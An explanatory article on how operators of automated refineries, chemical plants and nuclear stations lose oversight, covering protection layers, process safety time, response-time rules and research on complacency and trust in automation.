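# Why operators lose oversight of fast, highly automated industrial plants

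## What operators do in an automated plant

Oil refineries, chemical works, power stations and automated factories run mostly under automatic control. In a plant's control system, sensors measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and computers use the measurements to adjust valves and motors so that the plant stays at its set values. A few operators supervise this system from a control room, and their job is to step in when the plant departs from normal. Operators lose oversight when they are still at their desks but can no longer tell what the plant is doing or why, or can no longer act in time to prevent harm. The problem drew wide attention after 1979, when a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted while its operators misread its condition.

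### One level, from sensor to relief valve

The basic unit of automatic control is the control loop. In a refinery, for example, a loop may control the liquid level in a closed vessel that receives liquid from one part of the plant and passes it on to the next. A sensor measures the level, and a controller, today usually a small piece of software, compares the reading with a set value, such as half full. The controller opens the outlet valve slightly when the level is too high and closes it slightly when the level is too low. The sensor then measures the new level, and the controller corrects again. Operators only choose the set value and, when they want to position the valve themselves, switch the loop to manual.

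A control loop can fail because a sensor sticks, a valve jams, or liquid arrives faster than the outlet can pass it. When the level rises above its normal range, an alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator has to find the cause and respond. If the level keeps rising, a trip automatically stops the inflow at a fixed limit. If the trip also fails, the vessel fills and the pressure inside rises until it pushes open a relief valve, without any action by a computer or an operator. Engineers call each of these independent safeguards a protection layer. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) distinguishes trips from interlocks, which block an action that could start the hazard.

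The spacing between the layers depends on how fast the tank fills and how much time is allowed for each layer to stop the flow. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a body of British regulators and companies, gives an example in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, its guidance after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot. The tank is 20 metres high, holds 10,000 cubic metres and fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the level can rise four centimetres a minute. The group allows two minutes for the trip to stop the flow completely, so the trip sits eight centimetres below the top. It allows five minutes for an operator to answer the alarm and for the flow to stop, so the alarm sits another 20 centimetres down. For a similar tank, the group allows five more minutes for the control system to end a normal filling. Applying the same allowance here gives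 the first line of the table.

| Level | What should happen | Time to overflow at full rate |
|---|---|---|
| 19.52 m | Control system ends the filling | 12 minutes |
| 19.72 m | Alarm sounds, operator stops the flow | 7 minutes |
| 19.92 m | Trip stops the flow | 2 minutes |
| 20.00 m | Fuel spills | None |

This tank's process safety time, counted from the alarm, is the seven minutes until it overflows. A storage tank has no relief valve for excess liquid, so fuel that rises past the top spills out, and only the wall around the tank contains it.

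No single layer of protection is very reliable. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system will fail to take the correct action about one time in ten. It accepts a failure rate of one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Plants therefore need several layers, whose risk reductions multiply. *Designing Instrumentation and Control for Process Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, shows how five independent layers that each cut the risk tenfold reduce the accident rate from one a year to one in 100,000 years. If most of those layers are in one control computer, the risk falls only by a factor of 100, because a single fault can disable them together.

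HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) followed an investigation of a unit that captured petrol vapour at a fuel terminal. The unit's overfill protection and emergency shutdown both relied on the ordinary control system. When that system failed, the valves stayed open and liquid flowed through the unit and out of its air stack. Staff can also remove layers of protection. *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes an accident in which the pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked. The site habitually bypassed safeguards to keep production moving.

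### From turning valves to supervising loops

Operators once worked beside the equipment, reading local panels and turning valves by hand. Companies later brought the measurements into central control rooms, where instrument panels covered long walls. Nimmo (2005) recalls in *Operator consoles* that one person could hardly run such a panel alone, and that operators slid along it on wheeled chairs. From 1975 manufacturers sold distributed control systems, which spread the control work over many small computers and show the plant on screens. Operators adapted quickly, but Nimmo says they lost the view of the whole plant that the wall had given them, and he compares the early screens to a keyhole.

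Fewer people then covered more equipment. Kwekkeboom, in *Consolidation of refinery control rooms*, describes how several refineries merged their control rooms in the 1990s and early 2000s to cut operator numbers and improve efficiency. *Effective Control Center Design for a Better Operating Environment* (1999), a conference paper, reports that companies also hoped operators would have fewer distractions at a distance from the field. Nimmo, a consultant who carries out staffing studies, describes how a site can go from 28 operators who each do some control work, many with outdoor duties as well, to six who do only control work. He calls this change extreme and recommends a risk assessment first.

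Nobody seems to have established how many loops one person can supervise. The industry's rule of thumb is about 200, with an upper limit of around 280, but Nimmo and John Moscatelli found no study behind it when they wrote *Accurately Determine Console Operator Workload* for Chemical Processing. They also doubt that loops are the right thing to count. A small flow of wash water takes far less attention than the fuel supply to a furnace, and a unit fed from a storage tank is easier to run than one fed hot from a neighbouring unit, because disturbances in the neighbouring unit carry over.

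This kind of work is called supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, defines it strictly as work in which people set initial conditions, make occasional adjustments and receive information from a computer that itself closes the control loop. The name comes from a comparison with a manager, who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Sheridan's shorter account in *Automation* lists diagnosis as a separate function between monitoring and intervening. This fits the control room better, because finding out what has gone wrong is often the larger part of the job.

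During steady running, operators may have little to do except watch and occasionally change a set value. They have more to do during start-up, when vessels fill and heat from cold and readings pass through values that would be alarming in normal operation. In a shutdown, they take the plant through the same stages in reverse. A change of product requires new set values and new routes through the pipework, and for a time the output meets neither specification. When a fault occurs, operators must find the cause, decide whether the plant can keep running and bring it back to normal. Automatic protection does not relieve them of this work. According to Sheridan and Hennessy, automatic safeguards in a nuclear power station respond to extreme conditions, but operators take the follow-up actions and manage the less threatening failures entirely themselves.

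Ordinary tasks can also start an accident. An operator who opens the wrong routing valve may send fuel to a tank that has no room for it. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* calculates that if someone does a task once a week and makes a particular error one time in a hundred, the error occurs 52 × 0.01 = 0.52 times a year, or about once every two years. The alarm and the trip are there partly to catch such errors.

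### What designers leave to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why operators' duties are such an odd assortment. Designers may think operators unreliable and try to eliminate them, but they can automate only the tasks they can specify. Operators are left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and perhaps little support for doing them. Common, regular work is the easiest to specify, so the remaining tasks tend to be rare and hard. In some plants at the time, normal running and shutdown were automatic, while start-up and faults were handled manually. Operators also have to cope with designers' mistakes.

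Automation also makes operators' hard tasks harder by taking away the easy ones. Controlling a process by hand keeps operators in practice and aware of its current state. When they only watch, they gradually lose both advantages, and then they have to take over when something is already wrong.

Bainbridge argues that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more variables and more exact criteria. In her view, the operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at a higher level whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, the operator has no sound basis for judging the results either.

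That conclusion is strongest for individual decisions. Nobody can recompute every valve movement, but an operator can notice that a tank is filling when its level should be constant. Operators can supervise results as long as they know independently what the plant should be doing. This is easy for a constant level but much harder for a batch reaction, where the correct temperature changes as the reaction proceeds. Bainbridge points out that operators need special training or special displays to monitor such reactions.

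Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a brief paper that relies more on a handful of studies and practical cases than on systematic data. In one case, plant operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. The paper has nevertheless been very influential. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute with the same title, counts 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by November 2016. Strauch places the paper among the responses to Three Mile Island, after which managers, designers and regulators had called for removing human operators to eliminate human error. Strauch considers the problems it describes still unresolved.

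Some of the detail has dated. HSE now lists start-up and shutdown sequences among the functions that a control system may perform. Operators still have tasks of their own, but they probably meet them less often than before. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) identify an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly, that a machine can take over one task from a person without changing anything else. This assumption is false in a plant whose parts interact. They also object to treating human variability as a defect, because in their view people's improvised adjustments make up for the gaps in any design.

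### Three meanings of oversight

"Oversight" covers three abilities that an operator can lose separately: seeing what the plant does, understanding it, and changing the outcome in time. These correspond closely to the steps of an alarm response in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The operator must observe the alarm, diagnose the problem, plan a response and carry it out before the process passes the point of no return.

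Operators depend on instruments to see what the plant is doing. Sheridan and Hennessy accept that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything in it at once, so operators always work from the selection of information that sensors, screens and alarms present. If the gauge on the fuel tank sticks at 15 metres, the operator sees a steady reading while the tank continues to fill.

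Suppose instead that the gauge works and shows the level rising after the transfer should have ended. The operator sees the rise but does not yet know why it is happening. The inlet valve may have failed, someone may have opened the wrong route, or a colleague may have extended the transfer on purpose, and each cause calls for a different response. An operator on a well-run site may never have seen this before.

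A correct diagnosis helps only if it comes in time and the operator can act on it. An operator can close a remotely operated valve in moments, but if the only working valve is manual, the operator has to radio a colleague, who then has to walk to the valve and close it. If this takes eight minutes from the alarm, the tank overflows even though the operator diagnosed the problem correctly.

Operators who do not know what is wrong can often still press an emergency stop, and where stopping is quick and safe they may not need to know more. Bainbridge gives an aircraft in flight as an example of a system that people must stabilise because they cannot simply shut it down. How much operators need to understand therefore depends a good deal on whether the plant can easily reach a safe state.

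Failure usually begins when automation takes over the routine work and a few operators supervise many control loops. Because the automation rarely fails, they check it less and practise less. When a fault develops, the control system may compensate for it and keep the readings normal until it can no longer do so. The operators then discover an unfamiliar problem late, with many alarms sounding at once, and may not have enough time to understand it and act.

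## How much time a plant leaves its operators and how much they need

An operator can prevent an accident only if the response time is shorter than the process safety time. Engineers can often calculate the process safety time from the size of the equipment and the flows through it. Response time is harder to establish because it differs between people, faults and shifts. Regulators and companies apply minimum response times ranging from five minutes to an hour.

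### Calculating the time available

Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, describe how their engineering company works out the time behind each alarm. They take a measured quantity such as pressure and divide the distance it still has to travel by its speed:

process safety time = (hazard value − alarm value) ÷ rate of change

The alarm value is the reading at which the alarm sounds. The hazard value is the reading at which the harmful event happens, or at which nobody can reliably prevent it any more. Engineers seldom know the exact reading at which a vessel would burst, so Akintoye and Harrow use its design limit, which is normally conservative.

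One example is a distillation column in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for polyester. A furnace boils the liquid from the bottom of the column, and the vapour leaves at the top and condenses. The column normally runs at 0.6 barg (0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure), with an alarm at 0.9 barg and a design limit of 5.3 barg. If a valve in the vapour line shuts, the vapour cannot escape and the pressure climbs. At an illustrative rate of 0.44 bar a minute, the process safety time, counted from the alarm, is (5.3 − 0.9) ÷ 0.44 = 10 minutes. At twice that rate, it is five minutes.

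Setting the alarm lower would hardly help here. An alarm at 0.75 barg, halfway back to the normal pressure, would sound only 20 seconds sooner and would probably sound unnecessarily more often. Moving the alarm would help more in Akintoye and Harrow's example of a falling liquid level. The column normally holds liquid to 33% of the volume at its base, the alarm value is 20%, and below 5%, vapour can break through the bottom outlet. Raising the alarm value halfway to the normal level would lengthen the process safety time by more than 40% if the level fell steadily.

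The rate of change is the most uncertain part of the formula because it rarely stays constant as a fault develops. Akintoye and Harrow therefore first estimate it from the design flows, then check it on a dynamic simulation of the plant. To test the column, they shut the vapour valve in the model and tracked the pressure. In another run, they cut off the refrigerant to a condenser, and the gas leaving a compressor warmed from 62°C past the 80°C alarm towards the 120°C limit.

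The process safety times in these scenarios were all well below the 20 to 30 minutes that Akintoye and Harrow cite as the minimum response time for a safety alarm. That figure comes from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, which has since issued a fourth edition (EEMUA, 2024). Akintoye and Harrow conclude that none of these alarms is effective as a protection layer, so the plant can keep them but has to rely on automatic trips to prevent the accident.

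Engineers also disagree about when process safety time begins. The international standard IEC 61511, which Akintoye and Harrow quote, counts it from the failure, while their own formula counts it from the alarm. On the blocked column the difference is only about 40 seconds, the time the pressure takes to rise from normal to the alarm value. With a slow leak it could be hours. A table in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a refining trade publication, separates two periods, one from the initiating failure to the trip setting and the other from the trip setting to the design limit. Treating all the time after the failure as available to the operator overstates how long the operator has to respond.

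### What fills the response time

Akintoye and Harrow divide the operator's part of the response into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting. On the xylene column, the operator would hear the alarm, check that the pressure reading is real, work out that the vapour line has shut, decide to cut the fuel to the furnace, and do it. The plant then adds a lag, because the furnace and the liquid are still hot and vapour keeps forming for a while after the fuel stops. If that lag is three minutes, the operator has seven of the ten minutes. If the pressure rose twice as fast, the same lag would leave only two minutes out of five.

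Operators can take seconds or hours to detect a problem. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, point out that if operators find a problem only on rounds made every four hours, the detection time is at least four hours. If the evidence comes from a laboratory sample, the detection time includes the interval between samples and the time to carry, analyse and report them. Even when an alarm appears on the screen, operators may not attend to it immediately if many others arrive with it.

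Bridges and colleagues expect an operator to decide what to do in less than a minute when the alarm has a clear meaning and a prepared response, but they allow five minutes in a simple process and ten in a complex one. They trace the ten minutes to Swain's 1983 work on nuclear control rooms, in which operators had a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if they had at least that long. For both allowances, they assume that the signal is unambiguous and that the operator has a troubleshooting guide. If the operator would have to diagnose a novel fault, they do not let the company count the response as a protection layer, however much time there is.

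This exclusion is sensible, but it leaves out much of the work operators are needed for, since designers automate the familiar cases first. A short deadline can also make the operator's decision worse. Bainbridge notes that an operator who has to act quickly can do so only on minimum information, because it takes time to build up a wider knowledge of the plant's state. The operator of the xylene column might cut the furnace correctly without learning why the valve shut, or that the same failure has disturbed the next unit.

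Few companies publish operators' response times. Bridges and colleagues report drills at three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia. A supervisor or engineer gave a randomly chosen operator a card describing a critical alarm, then timed the response. In 98 tests covering 12 alarms, average response times ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and every operator took the correct action in time.

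These results are good, but they have important limitations. The card alerted operators to the problem, so they did not have to detect it themselves, and they faced only one known problem with no real danger. Each alarm was also tested only five to twelve times. Even with five successes in five tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. A company would need about 29 straight successes to show that operators fail less than one time in ten. All 98 tests together would put the failure rate below about 3%, but only if the alarms, sites and operators are similar enough to pool. Staff at the sites believed they could pool similar tasks because the results barely differed between operators or between alarms.

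### Response time as a distribution

An average is a poor guide to safety, because the slow responses are the ones that end in accidents. It is more useful to treat response time as a distribution and ask how much of it lies beyond the deadline:

probability of failure = probability that the time needed exceeds the time available

Suppose that response times follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. This distribution fits because it excludes negative times and has a long tail of slow responses. For illustration, we use an invented median of 4 minutes and an invented sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithms, of 0.7. About two thirds of responses then take between two and eight minutes. If operators have *t* minutes available, the probability that they fail to respond in time is 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/4) ÷ 0.7), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard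 bell curve below *x*.

| Time available | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1% |
| 10 minutes | 10% |
| 5 minutes | 37% |
| 2 minutes | 84% |

The average response in this example takes about five minutes, but one in ten takes longer than the ten minutes available. If the pressure in the xylene column rises twice as fast, operators have half as much time, and nearly four times as many responses come too late.

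The spread of response times matters as well as the typical time. If sigma were 1.0 and the median stayed at 4 minutes, about 5% of responses would miss a 20-minute deadline instead of 1%. Practice that sped up only the slowest responses could therefore make a plant much safer. The deadline is also uncertain, since a valve may shut fully or only halfway. If the time available varied around a median of ten minutes with a sigma of 0.5, independently of the operator, the failure rate would rise from 10% to about 14%.

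Nuclear researchers tried to base such distributions on data. In the early 1980s Oak Ridge National Laboratory studied operators' response times for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), using training simulators and records of real disturbances. The programme's final report, *Safety-related operator actions*, presents a computer model that predicts a probability distribution for the time operators take to complete an action correctly. A designer could compare that distribution with the time the plant allows.

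Everyday methods are coarser. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) adapts multipliers from SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error that the NRC published in 2005. Failure is certain if the time is inadequate. If the operator has about two thirds of the time the task should take, the error rate is ten times the nominal rate. It is half the nominal rate if the operator has at least twice the expected time and more than 20 minutes in all, and a tenth of the nominal rate with more than four times the expected time.

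In the invented distribution, if ten minutes counts as the expected time, cutting it by a third makes failure about 2.4 times as likely, and doubling it cuts the probability of failure to about a ninth. On Bridges's scale, a shortage of time raises that probability much more and a surplus lowers it much less. The difference for surplus time is probably a fault in the simple timing model, which assumes that everybody gets the right answer eventually, but an operator who settles on the wrong diagnosis may keep to it for an hour. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly warns inspectors that available time is never the only influence on operators' performance and may not be the main one.

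Bridges works through a case in which the time is nominal, the operators are somewhat tired, the site has no standard for spoken instructions, and each operator practises the response twice a year. The estimated probability of failure is 0.079, just under the 0.1 a company needs to count the response as a protection layer. If the time were barely adequate and nothing else changed, the estimate would be 0.79.

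### The thirty-minute rule and shorter minimums

Nuclear regulators avoid most of this calculation by not relying on operators in the first half hour after a fault. In Britain, ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, states that when a fault could do harm in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically and need no human action to work. The designer therefore has to provide equipment that can run unaided for that long, for example by storing enough cooling water.

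The 30 minutes is a design principle based on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would give a different answer for each event and each plant.

ONR counts time from when operators receive the indication that the plant needs a safety system. Suppose analysts expect the operators to finish their diagnosis and be ready to act after 18 minutes. The safety case still cannot rely on any action before minute 30, which leaves a 12-minute margin for error in the estimate. If the action takes five minutes, it ends at minute 35, and the company has to show that the safety system can start that late and still make the reactor safe. If the operators would need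 38 minutes to get ready, the company has to use 38 minutes instead of 30.

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) also uses 30 minutes but counts from the initiating event, while ONR counts from when the instruments reveal the fault. If the instruments take six minutes to reveal it, operators have 24 minutes left under WENRA's rule and 30 under ONR's. ONR notes that for many events the two starting points nearly coincide. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggests 30 minutes as a possible minimum for control-room actions and 60 for actions in the plant. ONR has no fixed 60-minute figure. When the control room directs a job in the plant, ONR expects at least 30 minutes for diagnosis, plus a realistic time to pass on the message, walk to the equipment and do the work.

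These rules restrict only what a safety case may assume, so operators are free to act sooner. They may start a safety system before it starts automatically, or try to restore one that has failed, but the design should stop them from switching off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it. ONR also accepts shorter times for some simple tasks. For example, a crane driver already controls the load, has few possible faults to consider and always responds by stopping the crane.

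In the United States, the NRC considered a time criterion and dropped it. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, the commission opened the question in 1978, when existing reactors relied on operators for some early actions. A 1982 evaluation assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. It estimated that new requirements would cost $72 million and gave the issue medium priority. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, plant-specific simulators, new emergency procedures and safety reviews of each plant had dealt with the concern. The early failure rate assumed in 1982 looks optimistic beside British practice, since HSE accepts one in 100 only as a best case.

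Some chemical companies work with much shorter times. Bridges and colleagues ask for more than 5 minutes if the operator can deal with the problem from the control room, and more than 10 if someone has to go into the plant. They count from when the measurement reaches the alarm setting until the point of no return. They also prefer to allow the operator no more than half of the process safety time, which must then exceed 10 minutes for a control-room response and 20 for one in the plant. The xylene column has exactly 10 minutes at the illustrative rate, so it just misses the control-room limit for process safety time. If the operator has less than 15 minutes, they require a calculation or drills and do not accept expert judgement alone.

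*Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) describes a similar rule of thumb, that trips should act within half the process safety time. Dearden sees it as a judgement about how much caution is appropriate.

| Source of the minimum | Time for the operator | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | 30 minutes | When operators receive the indication |
| WENRA | 30 minutes | At the initiating event |
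| EEMUA 191, 2007 edition | 20 to 30 minutes | At the alarm |
| Bridges and colleagues, control room | More than 5 minutes | At the alarm setting |
| Bridges and colleagues, in the plant | More than 10 minutes | At the alarm setting |

HSE divides alarms by the reliability that a company claims for them. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company may claim that an alarm and the operator's response reduce a risk by a factor of up to ten, which matches HSE's assumption that a typical operator fails one time in ten. To make this claim, the company must manage the alarm more strictly than ordinary ones, with documents, training and tests. If it claims a factor of more than ten, the sensor, alarm, operator and valve together count as a safety instrumented system and fall under IEC 61511, the standard that also governs trips. HSE refers to further conditions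 for such alarms, including independence from the control system and a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same.

The rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. The nuclear rule has to cover every fault in the design basis, including some that are hard to diagnose, and it determines the size of the safety equipment. The chemical minimums apply to one alarm at a time, with a known response, and the company can claim only a tenfold risk reduction for that response. ONR accepts that the 30-minute rule may have limited value in simpler facilities with few possible faults, if the operating company can justify a different figure.

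Physical constraints probably contribute too. A reactor designer can often gain half an hour by storing more water, but a distillation column that could absorb half an hour of trapped vapour would be very expensive to build. Chemical companies also have a reason to keep people involved, because an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Bridges and colleagues, who are consultants, stress this advantage.

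Five minutes nevertheless seems short, given the drill results Bridges and colleagues report. The average time was more than five minutes in seven of the 12 drilled responses, and the drills did not include detection. Some of those responses may have involved work in the plant, for which the minimum is ten minutes, but Bridges and colleagues do not list them separately. EEMUA's figure of 20 to 30 minutes is closer to nuclear practice, so there is no agreed figure within the process industries.

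### What makes a plant faster

The level in a tank rises at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow, divided by the floor area. The fuel tank in the British storage guidance takes seven minutes to fill from its alarm level to the top. If the company raised the flow by 20% and left the alarm where it was, the time would drop to 5.8 minutes. At the original flow, a tank with half the floor area would take 3.5 minutes. Higher throughput and smaller inventories therefore both leave operators less time to respond, and a company that increases production on old equipment should recalculate its alarm settings.

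Residence time, the average time that material spends in a vessel, gives a quick idea of how fast the vessel's contents can change. If the outlet of a half-full vessel shuts and the inflow continues, the vessel fills in one residence time. The textbook appendix *Introduction to Plantwide Control* gives figures for a hypothetical plant with a reactor and a distillation column. The reactor holds two and a half hours' worth of flow. The drum that collects the condensed vapour from the column holds 185 units of liquid and receives 1,600 an hour, which is about seven minutes' worth. An operator could spend an hour thinking about a problem with the reactor but would have to act almost at once on a problem with the drum.

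Process intensification leaves operators much less time because it makes the same product in far smaller equipment. Etchells (2004), a specialist inspector at HSE, notes in *Process Intensification* that many intensified processes have residence times of seconds instead of hours and respond faster to any change in conditions. Some may be unsuitable for use because nobody yet has a way to control them. Operators cannot supervise a process this fast by responding to alarms.

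Companies also intensify a process by running it hotter. AIChE's *Process Intensification* (2018) gives the usual rule that reaction rates double with every 10°C, and stresses that this applies to unwanted reactions too. This can severely cut the time operators have to respond. Suppose a reactor has lost its cooling, and when the alarm sounds it is 40°C below its limit and warming by 1°C a minute. At a constant rate, the operator would have 40 minutes. If the heating rate doubles with every 10°C, the first ten degrees take about seven minutes and the last ten take less than one, so the reactor reaches its limit after 13 and a half minutes. An operator who estimates the time left from the first few readings will therefore expect far too much.

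A smaller inventory also means a smaller accident, which may matter more than the lost time. Etchells describes a company that concentrated an explosive material in a glass-lined steel batch evaporator. If the lining broke, contact with the iron could set the material off. The company planned to detect the break, shut off the steam, cool the vessel and dump its contents, but it could not show HSE that these steps would be quick enough. It switched to a continuous evaporator that held only a few kilograms at a time and ran it remotely.

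Intensified equipment can still cause problems downstream, because a small vessel may have a large throughput. In another of Etchells's cases, a laboratory trial converted only 20% of its material. Several tens of litres of unreacted liquid flowed into a downstream vessel not designed for the reaction, and the reaction ran out of control there.

The links between units also affect how much time operators have. According to *Introduction to Plantwide Control*, engineers put surge tanks between the main units when continuous processing first spread. The level in these tanks could rise and fall, so a disturbance in the reactor did not reach the distillation column at once. If a surge tank holds half an hour's supply, the column's operators have half an hour to prepare when the reactor stops. Modern designers normally leave these tanks out because they cost money and take up space without making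 any product.

Designers also save money through heat integration, in which hot vapour from one column boils the liquid in another, and by recycling unreacted material to the reactor. Both increase the interaction between units, so a loss of vapour in the first column also reduces the heat supplied to the second, and a change in the reactor's output can travel round the recycle loop and back to the reactor. Operators then have to deal with several units at once, and the worst-looking reading may be far from the cause. In *Design Modifications for Improved Controllability of Integrated Plants*, Cui and Jacobsen (2002) describe chemical plants as increasingly tightly integrated and study how to put buffer tanks back to absorb disturbances.

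A plant can remain manageable when its parts are more tightly linked. *Control assessment for heat integrated systems* (Mauricio-Iglesias, Huusom and Sin, 2013) simulated a real ethanol plant with two columns that share heat and compared it with a version that used separate heaters. The separate heaters would have added 36% and 25% to the plant's energy use. The simulations included a 10% change in feed composition and 32 hours of ordinary disturbances. The integrated plant was somewhat harder to control, but the automatic controllers handled the disturbances, and the energy savings far outweighed the losses from poorer control. No operator took part in the simulation, so it shows how the plant behaves while the controllers work, whereas operators have to intervene mainly when the controllers fail.

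The case that plants have become faster rests largely on this kind of design reasoning. Etchells, AIChE and the plantwide-control textbook explain why a smaller or more integrated plant should leave operators less time, but they do not compare measured process safety times in older and newer plants. The size of the change is therefore unclear, and it surely varies. For example, a large storage tank fills no faster than it did forty years ago unless the flow into it has increased.

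Evidence about how speed affects operators is also indirect. Bainbridge reports a preliminary study, published by Ekkers and colleagues in 1979, that correlated control system characteristics with operators' own accounts of their health and sense of achievement. Fast process dynamics and frequent actions that operators could not carry out directly from their controls were associated with high stress, high workload and poor health. Processes that were easy to control, whether by hand or automatically, were associated with low stress and good health, as were, perhaps surprisingly, complex processes.

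Bainbridge warns that this summary greatly simplifies the results. The study reports a correlation, so the fast plants may have differed from the slow ones in other ways, such as staffing or the quality of their equipment. It also did not measure whether operators of fast plants missed more faults. A direct test would give trained operators the same fault on a simulator at several speeds and count how often they stopped it in time.

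## Why operators stop checking automation that rarely fails

Response-time calculations usually count from the moment an alarm sounds. If a gauge sticks or an alarm fails, no alarm sounds, and operators can discover the fault only by comparing the reading with other evidence, which they often do not do. Psychologists have described several reasons for this, which are easy to confuse because the operator's behavior looks the same in each case.

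### Attention, checking and advice

People become worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, published the classic experiments on it in 1948, after wartime radar operators had missed faint echoes. It does not depend on automation or on trust. An operator who has watched a tank level since midnight may not notice at four in the morning that it has begun to move.

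Complacency means checking automation less often than its real chance of failure warrants, and even an alert operator can be complacent. If a level gauge has been right for years and a start-up elsewhere needs attention, the operator may stop comparing the gauge with the amount pumped into the tank. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, checks it too rarely, and performs worse as a result. They see the core problem as a shift of attention towards manual work.

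Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own judgement. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) distinguishes two resulting errors. An omission error, which overlaps with complacency, occurs when operators miss a problem because the machine did not report it. A commission error occurs when they follow a wrong recommendation. For example, if diagnostic software wrongly diagnoses a fault in a tank's inlet valve, the operator may close that valve while fuel keeps arriving by another route. Operators can make a commission error even after looking at every relevant reading.

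### The flight-simulator experiment of 1993

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence of complacency. Forty people worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant at a low or a high level for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

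After about 20 minutes, participants using automation with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than those using automation whose reliability changed. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), reports that participants who looked for malfunctions themselves, on top of the other two tasks, detected more than 70% of them. The rate fell substantially when the automation took over looking for malfunctions.

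The effect disappeared when participants only had to monitor, and they then detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. The vigilance decrement is therefore a poor explanation, since it should affect people with no other tasks at least as badly. Participants who also had manual tasks seem to have shifted their attention to those tasks. The experiment compared constant with changing reliability, and the constant groups included people with poor automation, so predictable performance seems to have reduced checking even when that performance was mediocre. A later experiment that Merritt and colleagues cite did find that people detected more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

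Control room operators are most likely to become complacent in this way when they are busy. An operator starting up one unit by hand has good reason to leave the neighbouring unit to its controllers. On a night of steady running, the operator's situation is closer to that of the participants who only monitored, although a night shift is far longer than their half-hour sessions.

### Trust in simulated plants

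John Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports four experiments on trust with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants chose how much of the plant to control by hand and how much to leave to automatic controllers. They also rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their manual control.

Lee and his colleague Neville Moray found in 1994 that people often forgo automation when their confidence in doing the task themselves exceeds their trust in the machine. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) summarises this as one of their main findings. An operator can therefore rely on a controller without trusting it much. After years without practice, an operator may doubt the controller and still leave it on, because manual control seems riskier. Too many false alarms can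 also lower trust, and operators may then ignore a correct warning.

In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray found that the more participants trusted the automation in a simulated process plant, the less they monitored it. They also claimed that trust starts as faith, then comes to depend on dependability and finally on predictability. Lee, Yamani and colleagues tested this second claim in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) by giving undergraduates a simulated pasteuriser with various errors, and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Their replication examined how trust develops, so it leaves the link between trust and monitoring open, but that link now rests on a study whose other main claim did not hold up.

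People may also differ in how willing they are to monitor. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 online respondents how often they would check various automated systems under a heavy workload. Attitudes to monitoring, which are separate from general trust in machines, had a correlation of −0.42 with complacency in these imagined situations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in the answers. What people say they would do may differ from what they do on a busy shift.

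### Checking a fault-diagnosis aid

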